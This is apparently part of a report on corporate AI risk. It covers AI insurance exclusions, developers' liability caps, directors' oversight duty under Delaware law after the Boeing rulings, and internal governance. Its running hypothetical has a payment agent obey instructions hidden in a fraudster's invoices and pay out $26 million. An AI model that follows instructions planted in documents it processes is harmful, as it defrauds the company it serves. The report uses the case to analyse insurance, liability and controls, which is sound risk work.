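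Nobody has published a good count of how many policies contain these exclusions. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and a news report in April put state regulators' approval rate above 80%. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (Big “I”, 2026) gives an approval rate of just over 41%, with less than 1% refused, based on filings up to April 21. The lower figure may include filings that were still pending.

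Insurers don't always use an AI exclusion once it is approved. They often file a form to keep it in reserve, and AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the standard forms told Carrier Management that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

About 40% of the generative AI exclusions in the Big “I” article were for umbrella and excess policies, which start paying when an ordinary policy reaches its limit. A company could therefore have AI cover in its $2 million ordinary policy but not in the $25 million policy above it, which it would need after a catastrophe.

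### Policies that do not mention AI

Insurers use the term "silent AI" for policies that might pay for an AI loss because their wording doesn't mention AI. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was of this kind as of March 2026. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells dedicated AI cover and so benefits if buyers distrust their existing policies.

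The term comes from "silent cyber". In 2017 malware called NotPetya spread through companies around the world, and many of them claimed on policies that weren't written with cyberattacks in mind. The drug maker Merck and its insurers disputed a claim of about $1.4 billion, partly over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied, and settled only in January 2024. By then Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, had told its insurers to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses. Insurers seem to be moving toward explicit terms for AI losses too, and faster than they did for cyber.

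A policy that doesn't mention AI can favour the customer, because the insurer could have excluded AI explicitly. But the company may have to sue to be paid, so it can't rely on the money. Each insurer may also have its own reason to refuse a claim. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that insurers are narrowing each kind of policy separately, which can leave an event uncovered by any of them. If a hidden instruction made the manufacturer's agent pay a fraudster, the cyber insurer might argue that nobody had broken into the system, and the crime insurer might argue that the company's own software had authorised the payment.

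A company can look for gaps in its coverage before a loss. CSIS reports that security chiefs advise checking how a policy defines "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an AI agent does.

### The AI cover on sale

The oldest dedicated product is Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018. It backs a promise about a model's performance, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the model misses the target. This suits a vendor that wants to reassure its customers. It's less useful against a rare disaster, since a model could meet its accuracy target all year and still approve one ruinous payment.

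Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer in losses from AI errors, including hallucinations and underperformance. AIUC covers up to $50 million for failures of AI agents and requires certification for cover. Testudo, which began selling cover in January 2026, insures companies against claims by others over AI errors, injuries, leaked data and infringement.

Some insurers add AI coverage to existing policies. Coalition covers the cost of responding to a deepfake, but not necessarily money sent to the impostor. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

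$50 million would be plenty for the manufacturer, but it would need to check whether the policy pays for its own losses or only for claims by other people. Much of this cover is liability insurance, and a policy that pays an injured customer may not cover money the company itself loses.

Insurance limits are far too low for the largest AI developers. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, less than a third of the damage that counts as catastrophic under California's law. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, according to CSIS.

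Insurers may come to cover more AI losses. CSIS cites two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyber risk. The cyber market took about 20 years to develop, however, and a board has to plan with the policies it can buy now.

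### Why insurers fear thousands of losses more than one

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has argued that insurers may be able to bear a very large AI loss at one company, but cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Gallagher Re, which arranges insurance for insurers, similarly argues that a natural disaster has fairly clear limits in place and time, while a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across industries and countries (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*).

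Trout and colleagues estimate that three developers account for more than 80% of the business market for such models. Insurers can't diversify much by covering a bank, a hospital and a factory if all three use the same model.

Some specialists doubt that AI changes so much. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* describes a presentation by analysts at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter. One idea they explored was that AI alone doesn't create the kind of single point of failure that catastrophe models usually cover, though it is likely to make cyber events more frequent and severe. Trout and colleagues add that most companies building on these models keep another provider's model ready, and that developers have fixed known flaws quickly. A spare model works well in an outage but helps much less if the first model keeps running and makes plausible mistakes, because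 nobody knows to switch.

For now, insurers limit how much a single event can cost them across many policies by setting low coverage limits and excluding failures of the underlying model. The exclusion could surprise customers who expected their AI insurance to cover such failures. It could also lead to long disputes, because without detailed logs the parties may be unable to tell whether the model or the customer's settings caused the loss.

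Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cover catastrophes up to the low tens of billions of dollars, with difficulty, and to offer almost no cover above $50 billion. They suggest a layered scheme like the one for American nuclear power, in which insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, and the government backs both layers. CSIS also favours preparing a federal scheme, but notes that reactors are at known sites, while a model failure could appear as thousands of separate losses, so officials would need a rule for deciding when those losses count as one catastrophe.

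### What directors' and officers' insurance does

Directors' and officers' insurance, or D&O, protects the people who run a company when someone sues them over how they ran it. It pays for their lawyers and often for a settlement. If the company has already paid these costs, the policy can reimburse it. If the company is bankrupt and can't pay, the policy pays on the directors' behalf, so it may be all that protects their savings. Many policies also cover the company itself against some claims by investors. Policies normally exclude deliberate fraud once a court has established it.

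If an AI agent sent a company's money to a fraudster, D&O insurance could pay to defend the directors against shareholder claims that they had ignored warnings about the agent, but it wouldn't replace the money.

A broad AI exclusion could remove that protection. According to Carrier Management, Berkley's exclusion reportedly extends to a company's policies and procedures on AI and to any breach of a legal duty in using it. It would probably apply to a claim that directors oversaw AI badly, which is the claim they should most expect after a catastrophic AI loss. Fenwick reports that several insurers have introduced "absolute" AI exclusions in this kind of policy.

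D&O policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, no matter when the decision behind them was made. So if an insurer adds an AI exclusion at renewal, directors can lose cover for a decision they made two years earlier.

Directors should therefore ask for the new wording well before the renewal date. Jones Day suggests negotiating to delete the exclusion or to exempt incidental uses of AI. Directors should also expect questions about governance. *Could AI lawsuits expose D&O's pricing problem?* (Snape, 2026) reported in December that brokers were facing tougher ones.

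### What the developers' contracts promise

CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event, and describes Anthropic's terms as comparable. A customer that had paid $100,000 in that period could recover at most $100,000, however much it had lost.

The main exception is intellectual property. CSIS reports that both developers, along with Microsoft and Google, indemnify customers against infringement claims, promising to bear the cost. The promise doesn't cover injury, discrimination, defamation, fraud, cyberattacks or regulatory penalties, where the ordinary cap applies. Hill and Pocock's *Smart Systems, Blind Spots* likewise finds that vendors' caps and narrow indemnities leave deployers exposed, while courts and regulators increasingly hold deployers responsible.

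Developers have a reasonable case for capping their liability. Without a cap, one faulty update could bring claims from thousands of customers, and a developer can't accept that risk for a modest fee, for much the same reason that insurers won't. But customers have less influence over the model's quality than the developer does, and CSIS reports that large companies accept these terms because they have so few developers to choose from.

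A deployer that buys through a vendor may recover even less. Suppose a payment software vendor pays a developer $1 million a year and serves a hundred manufacturers. If the model fails at all of them, the vendor can recover at most $1 million from the developer, or $10,000 per manufacturer.

A contract's liability cap generally binds only those who agreed to it. A third party injured with the model's help could still sue the developer for whatever the law allows.

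### Who pays when the manufacturer loses $26 million

Suppose a fraudster gets a fake company onto the manufacturer's list of approved suppliers and hides instructions in its invoices. The agent pays the fake company $2 million a day, the most the bank allows, for 13 days. The manufacturer has ordinary insurance but no dedicated AI policy. Its crime policy covers up to $5 million, but only $1 million for payments made on fraudulent instructions. It pays the software vendor $240,000 a year under a contract that caps liability at 12 months' fees.

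| Who might pay | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | $2 million | They freeze the last payment; the rest has moved on |
| Crime insurer | $1 million | The lower limit for fraudulent instructions applies |
| Cyber insurer | $0 | The policy pays for investigators but not for stolen money |
| General liability insurer | $0 | The policy covers harm to others |
| Software vendor | $240,000 | The cap applies, and the vendor pays only if it was at fault |
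| Model developer | $0 | The manufacturer has no contract with it |
| Manufacturer | $22.76 million | Nobody else pays |

These terms are invented, and a better policy could greatly change the result. Raising the limit for fraudulent instructions to $10 million would cut the manufacturer's share to $13.76 million.

In either case, the company's share of the loss is below the $25 million that would leave it unable to pay its debts, but it could still fail while waiting for money it's owed. On the day it discovers the fraud, it has $14 million in the bank, $1 million less than it needs for a normal month, and it has unpaid suppliers because the fraud used up the daily cap. The insurer will investigate before paying, and the vendor may dispute that it was at fault. A credit line arranged in advance might do more to save the company than a larger policy would.

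If a faulty model update instead makes the agent overpay genuine suppliers by the same $26 million, the crime policy pays nothing, because there was no crime. A dedicated AI policy might not pay either, if it excludes failures of the underlying model. The manufacturer's best chance of recovering the money is from the suppliers, who would normally have to return it or deduct it from later bills.

If the company's AI injures outsiders, insurance may cover only a small part of the claims. With $200 million in claims and $27 million of liability cover, the company would owe $173 million itself. If every layer of its cover excluded generative AI, it would owe the full $200 million.

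### Whether insurers can regulate AI

Insurers lose money when their customers have accidents, so they have a reason to find out which precautions work and to require them. AIUC's Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that government rules are hard to get right and that developers are retreating from voluntary commitments. He sees insurance as a third option, though AIUC would profit from it.

Insurers have promoted safety in other fields. They helped to found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when electrical equipment was causing fires, and its safety mark became a test of whether equipment was insurable. Trout and colleagues also describe how American malpractice insurers shared their claims records with anaesthetists, who used them to develop safer methods. Doctors who adopted these methods paid 15–25% lower premiums. Anaesthesia deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000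 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues say the project is widely considered a major reason.

Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging precedent. CSIS summarises research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to enforce good security. Insurers may even have helped finance the attackers by reimbursing ransoms. CSIS believes that AI insurers could do better if independent bodies verified customers' systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, sponsored the CSIS research.

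AI insurers would have to assess systems that change within months, and they lack good tools for doing so. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) reports the broker's view that developers' current tests were not designed for pricing insurance and show too little about how a model behaves in real use. Insurers may also prefer secrecy after an accident. Trout and colleagues acknowledge evidence that some insurers have helped customers hide damaging information to avoid lawsuits.

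An exclusion includes no guidance on how to use AI safely. CSIS argues that for many businesses, being unable to insure an activity effectively prohibits it, which would make exclusions a harsh form of regulation. That may be true where customers or lenders require proof of insurance, but other companies can continue the activity uninsured.

Policy limits also weaken insurers' incentive to demand precautions. An insurer that covers the first $50 million of a loss has no direct financial reason to demand a precaution that only reduces the damage above that amount. This hardly matters for the manufacturer, because $50 million is more than it has in the bank. But if a developer's model might cause $10 billion of harm, the insurer would pay only 0.5% of it. Insurers could plausibly make companies more careful about payment fraud and leaked data, but at current limits they have little reason to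 focus on mass harm.

A board can learn about its company's AI risks by trying to buy insurance. An insurer that refuses to quote, or asks who can switch an AI agent off and gets no clear answer, has found a problem that the directors should know about.

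## The legal duty of directors and officers to oversee risk

When insurance and contracts leave a company with most of a large loss, its shareholders may try to recover the money from its directors and officers. In the United States, the shareholders' chances depend mainly on the law of the state where the company is incorporated. About two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, according to Patrick Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank.

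Directors of Delaware companies must set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them and act on its warnings. Shareholders who sue over this duty of oversight have to show bad faith, so a board that tried to oversee a risk and failed will nearly always win. No Delaware court appears to have applied the duty to AI yet, but an August 2026 ruling about Boeing gives a good idea of how one would.

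### Why a charter can excuse carelessness but not disloyalty

Directors owe their company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and think before they decide. They also owe it a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit.

Delaware lets a company's charter, its founding document, free directors from paying damages for carelessness. The legislature allowed this in 1986, a year after the state's Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company too hastily. Without this protection, a director who earned $100,000 a year from the manufacturer could owe $26 million for one careless vote about its payment agent. Few people would take the job on those terms, and those who did would probably vote against anything risky. Shareholders can sensibly agree to bear the cost of honest mistakes, because they can spread their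 money over many companies.

Shareholders have no similar reason to excuse directors who knowingly neglect the company, and Delaware doesn't let a charter do so. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) explains that a negligent failure of oversight falls under the duty of care, while a sustained or conscious failure is bad faith and breaches the duty of loyalty. If the charter has the usual clause, shareholders can collect from the directors only by proving bad faith.

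### How the courts built the duty

The duty's usual name comes from Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors for referrals. In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about the state's companies, approved a settlement with Caremark's shareholders. Later courts drew from its opinion two ways in which directors can be liable:

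- They utterly fail to set up any system for reporting risks to the board.
- They have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, or ignore the warnings it produces, which lawyers call red flags.

*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that a failure of oversight breaches the duty of loyalty, so a charter can't excuse it. But the court required proof that directors knew they were not doing their job. It ruled for AmSouth's directors because they had a reporting system and had seen no red flags.

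For years afterwards, almost any reporting system seemed to satisfy the duty. That changed with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which arose after a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell killed three people. The company recalled all its products, laid off more than a third of its workers and ran so short of cash that it had to accept a private equity investment on poor terms, according to Food Safety News' *The Blue Bell Ice Cream Listeria Outbreak and Its Fallout* (2019).

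Blue Bell's managers dealt with food safety, but the board had no committee for it and no regular process for hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' claim proceed even though they had not shown that directors ignored a specific warning. A board needs its own system for monitoring a "mission critical" risk, such as food safety at an ice cream company, and cannot simply rely on managers to mention problems.

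In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* reports that shareholders alleged the board had no committee directly responsible for airplane safety. They also alleged that directors consciously disregarded red flags about the flight-control software after the first crash. The court let the claims proceed, and the parties settled.

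In a 2023 case about McDonald's former head of human resources, the court extended the duty to officers, the senior executives who run the company. An officer's duty covers their own area, which the company largely defines, although British financial regulators require firms to put senior managers' responsibilities in writing. A chief financial officer's area normally includes payments and the accounts. If the manufacturer's CFO learned that the agent was paying invoices without matching them to orders, and neither fixed the problem nor told the board, the CFO could be liable even if the directors were not.

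Officers also have less protection than directors. Since 2022 Delaware has let companies use their charters to shield senior officers from liability for some careless decisions, but not in suits by the company or on its behalf.

### What Boeing's board knew before the next accident

Boeing's settlement brought the company $237.5 million. In the years after the crashes, Boeing also created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, promised to have at least three directors with relevant technical or safety expertise, and separated the jobs of chief executive and chair.

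On January 5, 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, flew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers at the factory had removed four bolts to repair rivets and had not put the bolts back. They kept no record of the removal and closed the plug without a quality inspection. Regulators grounded 171 planes and later identified 97 alleged instances of noncompliance.

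Shareholders sued again, and Zurn (2026) dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, on August 13. Her opinion describes a board that constantly heard about manufacturing problems. Directors discussed airplane safety at every board meeting, and the safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024.

| What the directors heard | What managers or the board did |
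|---|---|
| Many workers were new after pandemic layoffs | Expanded training and reported on it regularly |
| Spirit AeroSystems, which made about 70% of each 737 MAX, supplied defective parts | Set up repair stations and a quality plan; the board approved a $100 million investment in Spirit |
| Workers left debris inside aircraft | Improved tools and planted objects to see whether inspectors found them |
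| Workers were repairing defects and doing jobs out of sequence | Worked on causes such as supplier defects |
| Workers used wrong tools and unapproved parts | Tracked tools and tightened control of parts |
| Employees alleged retaliation and interference with safety certification | Ran a confidential reporting programme and strengthened anti-retaliation rules |
| Workers wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete | Investigated causes, required training and tracked certifications |

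The shareholders' complaint spent 95 pages presenting such reports as red flags.

### Why the reports did not prove bad faith

A claim that directors harmed the company belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders can bypass the board if they show that most directors couldn't decide impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. The Boeing shareholders had to show this before they could question witnesses or demand emails. Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Reaffirms Bar Against Discovery to Plead Demand Futility* reports that the judge, Morgan Zurn, even refused them documents that the parties had already exchanged in a related federal case. The shareholders relied mainly on board papers that Boeing had to give them on request.

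A report counts as a red flag only if it warns directors that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, and does so clearly enough that ignoring it would be a conscious neglect of duty. It must also concern much the same problem that later caused the harm. Zurn found that the reports fell short for several reasons.

Many of them described business risks. Inexperienced workers and late parts make mistakes more likely, but neither is illegal, and directors have wide discretion over how to manage such problems.

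Other reports were too vague. The 2022 and 2023 compliance reports mentioned formal actions by the aviation regulator. The shareholders argued that these actions concerned missing records of removed parts, one of the failures behind the accident, but offered no evidence that the directors knew what the actions were about.

Some reports described a serious problem and a plan to fix it. The rate of wrongly certified steps stayed steady from 2021 to 2023, and managers told the audit committee that their efforts had not yet meaningfully improved it. Zurn considered this a risk that managers were still working on and that did not clearly require the board to step in.

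The shareholders also failed to connect the reports of debris, poor tool control and retaliation to the missing bolts, and Zurn concluded that those risks had nothing to do with the accident. She used the term "yellow flags" for reports of general operational risks and of problems that managers were already addressing.

In a separate claim, the shareholders accused the board of approving production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. They compared this claim to a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly broken mine safety laws on purpose to save money. Zurn found nothing similar at Boeing, which had repeatedly delayed production increases when problems arose.

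Zurn's treatment of the vague reports is the most open to criticism. A board that never asks what a regulator's formal action concerns may be legally safer than one that asks and responds badly. Two years without improvement could also suggest that a plan isn't working. But Zurn warned that the shareholders' theory would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. If courts accepted that theory, directors would have a reason to want fewer reports.

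Lawyers disagree about how much the Boeing decision changed. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) treats it as a restatement of long-standing law, while Yim, Cohen and Weiden's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* reads it as narrowing the duty. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) notes that since 2023 the court has dismissed several oversight claims but allowed others in which shareholders gave detailed facts about ignored red flags. One case that went ahead concerned Regions Bank, which had paid a $50 million penalty and about $141 million to customers, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims in Shareholder Derivative Action*.

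### How the duty would apply to AI

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by May 14, 2026 (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*), and none seems to have done so by early December.

Shareholders have started to file claims elsewhere. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a suit in a California federal court that accuses the board of Google's parent company of ignoring signs that the company was misleading the public and training AI unlawfully on creative works, images and voiceprints. These are only allegations so far, but they concern breaking the law, so they fit the duty of oversight better than a complaint that an AI product made mistakes.

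The closest precedent is a cybersecurity case. Hackers had used SolarWinds software to break into the systems of the company's customers, and shareholders claimed that its board had neglected the danger. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, notes that the court acknowledged that cybersecurity is mission critical for online service providers. The court still dismissed the claim in 2022, observing that no Delaware case had imposed liability solely for a failure to monitor business risk.

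Delaware courts treat preventing crimes against the company as a business matter unless a law requires particular precautions. A fraud on the manufacturer's payment agent would therefore be a business risk. But a bank whose AI misses money laundering, or an employer whose AI rejects applicants because of their race, may be breaking the law.

New legislation can turn a business risk into a legal one. California now requires large AI developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a board that knew the company was ignoring its framework would be much more exposed to liability than one that had only underestimated a danger.

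### Two boards with the same loss

Suppose the manufacturer is a Delaware company and loses $26 million to the fake supplier. In one version, its board never received a report on the payment agent, no committee was responsible for the agent, and the CFO had told directors only that invoices now cost less to process.

Shareholders would argue, as in the Blue Bell case, that the board had no system for overseeing a central risk. The agent handles payments equal to 60% of the company's revenue, and its failure could ruin the company. But the audit committee probably received general reports on payments and financial controls, which would make it hard to show that the directors had utterly failed to set up a system. For that reason, and because the fraud was a business risk, the court would probably dismiss the claim. The shareholders would have a better chance if the company were publicly traded,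 because federal law would then require it to maintain adequate accounting controls.

The claim would be much stronger if the company made brakes, used AI to inspect them and had no board process for hearing about their safety. If faulty brakes then killed people, the case would closely resemble Blue Bell's. Product safety would be central to the business whether a person or an AI system did the inspections.

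In the other version, the board received a quarterly report on the payment agent. The latest report showed that staff had caught 93% of the forged invoices planted as a test, short of the board's 95% target. The directors debated the result and asked for a second person to approve every new supplier. The CFO promised to arrange this by the next quarter, but the fraud happened before it was in place.

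After the Boeing ruling, these shareholders would almost certainly lose. The directors knew about a weakness and were acting on it, and a court wouldn't ask whether they should have acted faster. They would risk liability only if they had ignored something much more specific, such as an internal auditor's warning that the agent was paying a supplier that had never delivered anything.

Directors lose some of this protection if the company goes bankrupt. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) discusses a claim against the leaders of a bankrupt drug maker that survived a motion to dismiss. Because the company was suing, it did not have to show that the old board was unable to judge the matter impartially, and the court asked only whether the claim was reasonably conceivable. If a loss destroyed the manufacturer, its directors would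 therefore be easier to sue than if the company survived, and they would depend on their directors' and officers' insurance.

### When the board's warnings come from AI

Many companies use AI to screen transactions, look for unusual activity and sort employees' complaints, so a model may determine which problems reach the board. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, the law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that this leaves the legal test unchanged but affects how directors can prove their good faith. Directors can't consciously ignore a warning that the AI never produced, but they could be acting in bad faith if they consciously ignore signs that the AI has stopped working, which Matera calls second-order red flags.

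One such sign is a conflict between the model's results and outside evidence, such as complaints from whistleblowers or inquiries from regulators. Matera's earlier essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a fall in alerts may be as worrying as a rise. If the manufacturer's fraud detector normally flags 40 payments a month but flags only three after an update, while suppliers are complaining about unpaid bills, directors should ask whether it still works.

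Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on competent experts, including outside vendors. Matera warns that directors have to reconsider this reliance from time to time. He recommends putting a manager in charge of the monitoring system, testing it periodically and giving staff a way to report anomalies to the board. Directors don't need to understand how the model works internally.

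The Boeing ruling may make second-order red flags hard to use in court. A fall in alerts suggests something could be wrong but doesn't show what, and Zurn required a close connection between the warning and the eventual harm. Matera's examples are probably more useful to directors who want to catch a failing system than to shareholders who want to sue.

### Whether the duty makes companies safer

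Law firms generally urge boards to treat AI as a central risk. Akin argues that scattered controls in individual departments are not enough, and that even well-governed companies may lack the reporting systems the duty requires. Meson warns that a board could create a liability problem before anyone turns on an AI tool.

Such warnings can help sell legal services, and existing rulings don't support the broadest of them. Shareholders have sued after deaths, large penalties or other serious harm. A company that uses AI only to draft emails doesn't need a board committee to oversee that use. Meson also says the strictest standard applies only when AI affects a risk central to the business.

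Critics of the duty can point out that directors are very rarely held to account. Shareholders filed the Blue Bell case in 2017, but it didn't go to trial until February 2026. The company's vice president of operations testified that the former chief executive had halted listeria testing in 2011 after tests found possible contamination (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026)). The former chief executive testified that leaders regularly reviewed safety inspection reports (Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026)). Shortly after the trial ended in late March, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still described a win for the directors as highly probable. Insurers have often paid to settle other oversight claims, so the directors may pay nothing themselves.

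The duty also does little for injured outsiders. The $237.5 million from the first Boeing settlement went to Boeing, and the families of the 346 people who died had to seek compensation in other ways. In 2025, for example, Boeing agreed with the Justice Department to pay another $444.5 million to the victims' families and beneficiaries. If an AI model caused mass harm, any money recovered through an oversight claim would likewise go to the developer. If the developer was bankrupt, its creditors, including the victims, might benefit.

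Another criticism is that directors can satisfy the duty with paperwork. Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* offers sample minutes in which directors ask about a backlog in checking AI models and request written answers within 30 days. The law firm considers this the kind of engagement that satisfies the duty. But a board could record the same questions and requests every quarter while the backlog grew.

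Good records did not prevent Boeing's door plug accident, but the company's safety committee met within a day of it, and some members were due to join a factory inspection less than two weeks later. The board had no such committee when the first 737 MAX crashed in 2018. The legal duty gives companies a reason to set up a body that hears about problems and responds to them, but it does much less to ensure that the response works, so a board can meet the duty and still leave the company exposed to a loss it can't survive.

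### Suits over what a company says about its AI

Investors usually find it easier to sue over misleading statements. Because they sue for their own losses, they don't have to show that the board is unable to judge the claim. They can also compare what the company said with what it did. They still need to show that the statement mattered to investors and, in a typical fraud claim, that whoever made it knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

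Boeing's shareholders had more success with this kind of claim when a federal court allowed securities claims related to the door plug accident to proceed, including some against directors. Zurn did not think this ruling helped the oversight case before her, because the federal claims concerned what Boeing had disclosed about its oversight rather than the oversight itself.

To impress investors, companies may exaggerate what their AI does or how carefully they supervise it, a practice known as AI washing. If the manufacturer announced that staff checked every payment, when a clerk saw only those the agent was unsure about, investors could sue over that statement once the fraud became public and the share price fell, even if the board's oversight had been good enough to defeat a claim in Delaware.

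Companies may soon make more of these statements. Akin reports that in December 2025 a Securities and Exchange Commission advisory committee recommended that companies disclose how their boards oversee AI. Lawsuits also appear to be increasing. In October 2026 the CLS Blue Sky Blog listed a headline about a surge in AI-related securities filings. Before the manufacturer publishes a claim about human review, someone outside the payments department should check how many payments a person reviews.

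## Who is responsible inside a company that deploys AI

Directors can oversee an AI agent only if specific managers run it, report on it and have the authority to stop it. Many companies divide this work using the three lines model, but companies differ widely over which executive should be in charge of AI.

### The three lines at the manufacturer

The first line is the managers and staff who run an activity and own its risks. The second line is specialists in fields such as risk, security and law, who set rules and challenge the first line's decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks both and reports to the board.

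The three lines of defense model spread after the 2008 financial crisis, when bank regulators began to recommend it, according to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022). In a 2015 survey that the paper cites, 75% of the internal auditors who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

At the manufacturer whose AI agent pays its suppliers, the accounts payable department is the first line. Its head owns the risk of wrong payments, as they did when clerks made the payments. The software vendor is outside the three lines. It may owe the manufacturer money if its product fails, but the head of accounts payable still has to explain the loss.

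The manufacturer has no chief risk officer, so its second line is a risk manager in the legal department and the chief information security officer. They might bar any agent from both adding a supplier and paying it. They should also ask accounts payable why the agent may pay when it is 95% confident in a match, rather than requiring 99%, and be able to refuse permission if the answer is poor.

The security chief works in two lines, because managing the agent's login is first-line work and writing the rules for all logins is second-line work. Schuett makes a similar point about company lawyers, who are in the first line if they are responsible for compliance and in the second if they only advise.

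The internal auditors check whether accounts payable follows the rules and whether the second line notices violations. They should not design the agent's controls.

### Which decisions belong to whom

The three lines don't settle who makes each decision, so the company has to write that down. The manufacturer could divide the main decisions like this:

| Decision | Who decides | Who else takes part |
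|---|---|---|
| Letting an agent make payments | The board | The CFO proposes it; the risk manager gives a written opinion |
| Setting the daily payment cap | The CFO, up to a maximum set by the board | The risk manager must agree to any increase |
| Setting the confidence threshold | The head of accounts payable | The risk manager can refuse a lower one |
| Stopping the agent | Anyone in accounts payable or security | They tell the CFO within an hour |
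| Restarting it | The CFO | The security chief must agree in writing |
| Reporting an incident | Whoever finds it | The risk manager decides how serious it is |

The board approves any use of AI whose failure could ruin the company. Managers can decide on tools for drafting emails, because approving each one would waste the board's few meetings.

A junior clerk who has doubts about the agent should be able to cut off its access without asking anyone, because a mistaken stop does little harm. The agent pays about 95 invoices each working day, worth about $1.4 million in total, and most suppliers can wait a day for their money. A day of undetected fraud could cost $2 million. The manufacturer would need a different rule for AI that runs a furnace, because a sudden stop could cause damage.

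Restarting is riskier because the people who want the agent back may not yet know why it failed. That is a good reason to require two signatures, one from outside the CFO's department.

### What 200 chief financial officers said

The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 200 chief financial officers at North American organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. It asked them who had the most responsibility for AI governance at their company.

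| Who owns AI governance | Share of CFOs | Number of CFOs |
|---|---|---|
| Chief information security officer | 33% | 66 |
| The CFO | 19% | 38 |
| Chief executive | 12% | 24 |
| AI governance committee | 8% | 16 |
| Board or its audit committee | 4.5% | 9 |
| Chief risk officer | 0.5% | 1 |

These shares add up to 77%, so about 46 CFOs presumably gave some other answer, such as the chief information officer.

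Of the 200 survey respondents, 43% were confident in their organisation's AI governance and 53.5% were only somewhat confident. Their companies had adopted AI quickly. Almost all (93%) reported extensive or modest use across several key functions. Less than three years earlier, 66% had said their companies were still experimenting with generative AI, or only reading and talking about it.

The most common difficulty in building a governance framework, named by 59% of respondents, was managing risk under pressure to deploy AI quickly. Their main internal concerns included uncertain or opaque costs (46%), a lack of confidence in using AI in key operations (35%), and mistakes by AI (25%). Their external concerns included lawsuits over protected or private content (43%) and cybersecurity (41%).

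In their own departments, 51% used AI for routine productivity tasks such as drafting emails, 44% for planning and budgeting, and 41% for analysing financial data. A person can usually read the output before anyone acts on it, but this is harder with an agent that makes payments.

The variety of owners shows that large companies have no standard choice. A security chief makes sense if the main danger is an attack or a data leak, but may be little help with an agent that overpays real suppliers when nobody has broken in. The single vote for a chief risk officer may mean only that few of these companies have one.

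The spread does not prove that anyone is confused either, because "governance" could mean writing the company's AI policy, approving new tools or answering for losses, and in the three lines model different people do these things. A security chief could be responsible for the policy and the head of accounts payable for the payments.

Deloitte asked only CFOs, which is the larger gap in the evidence. Security chiefs at the same companies might have named themselves less often than the CFOs named them, or might have named the CFO. So the survey can't show how often two executives each think the other is in charge, which is the failure a board should worry about most. The confidence figures have a similar weakness, because the CFOs who said they owned AI governance were rating their own work.

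### Where the board puts AI oversight

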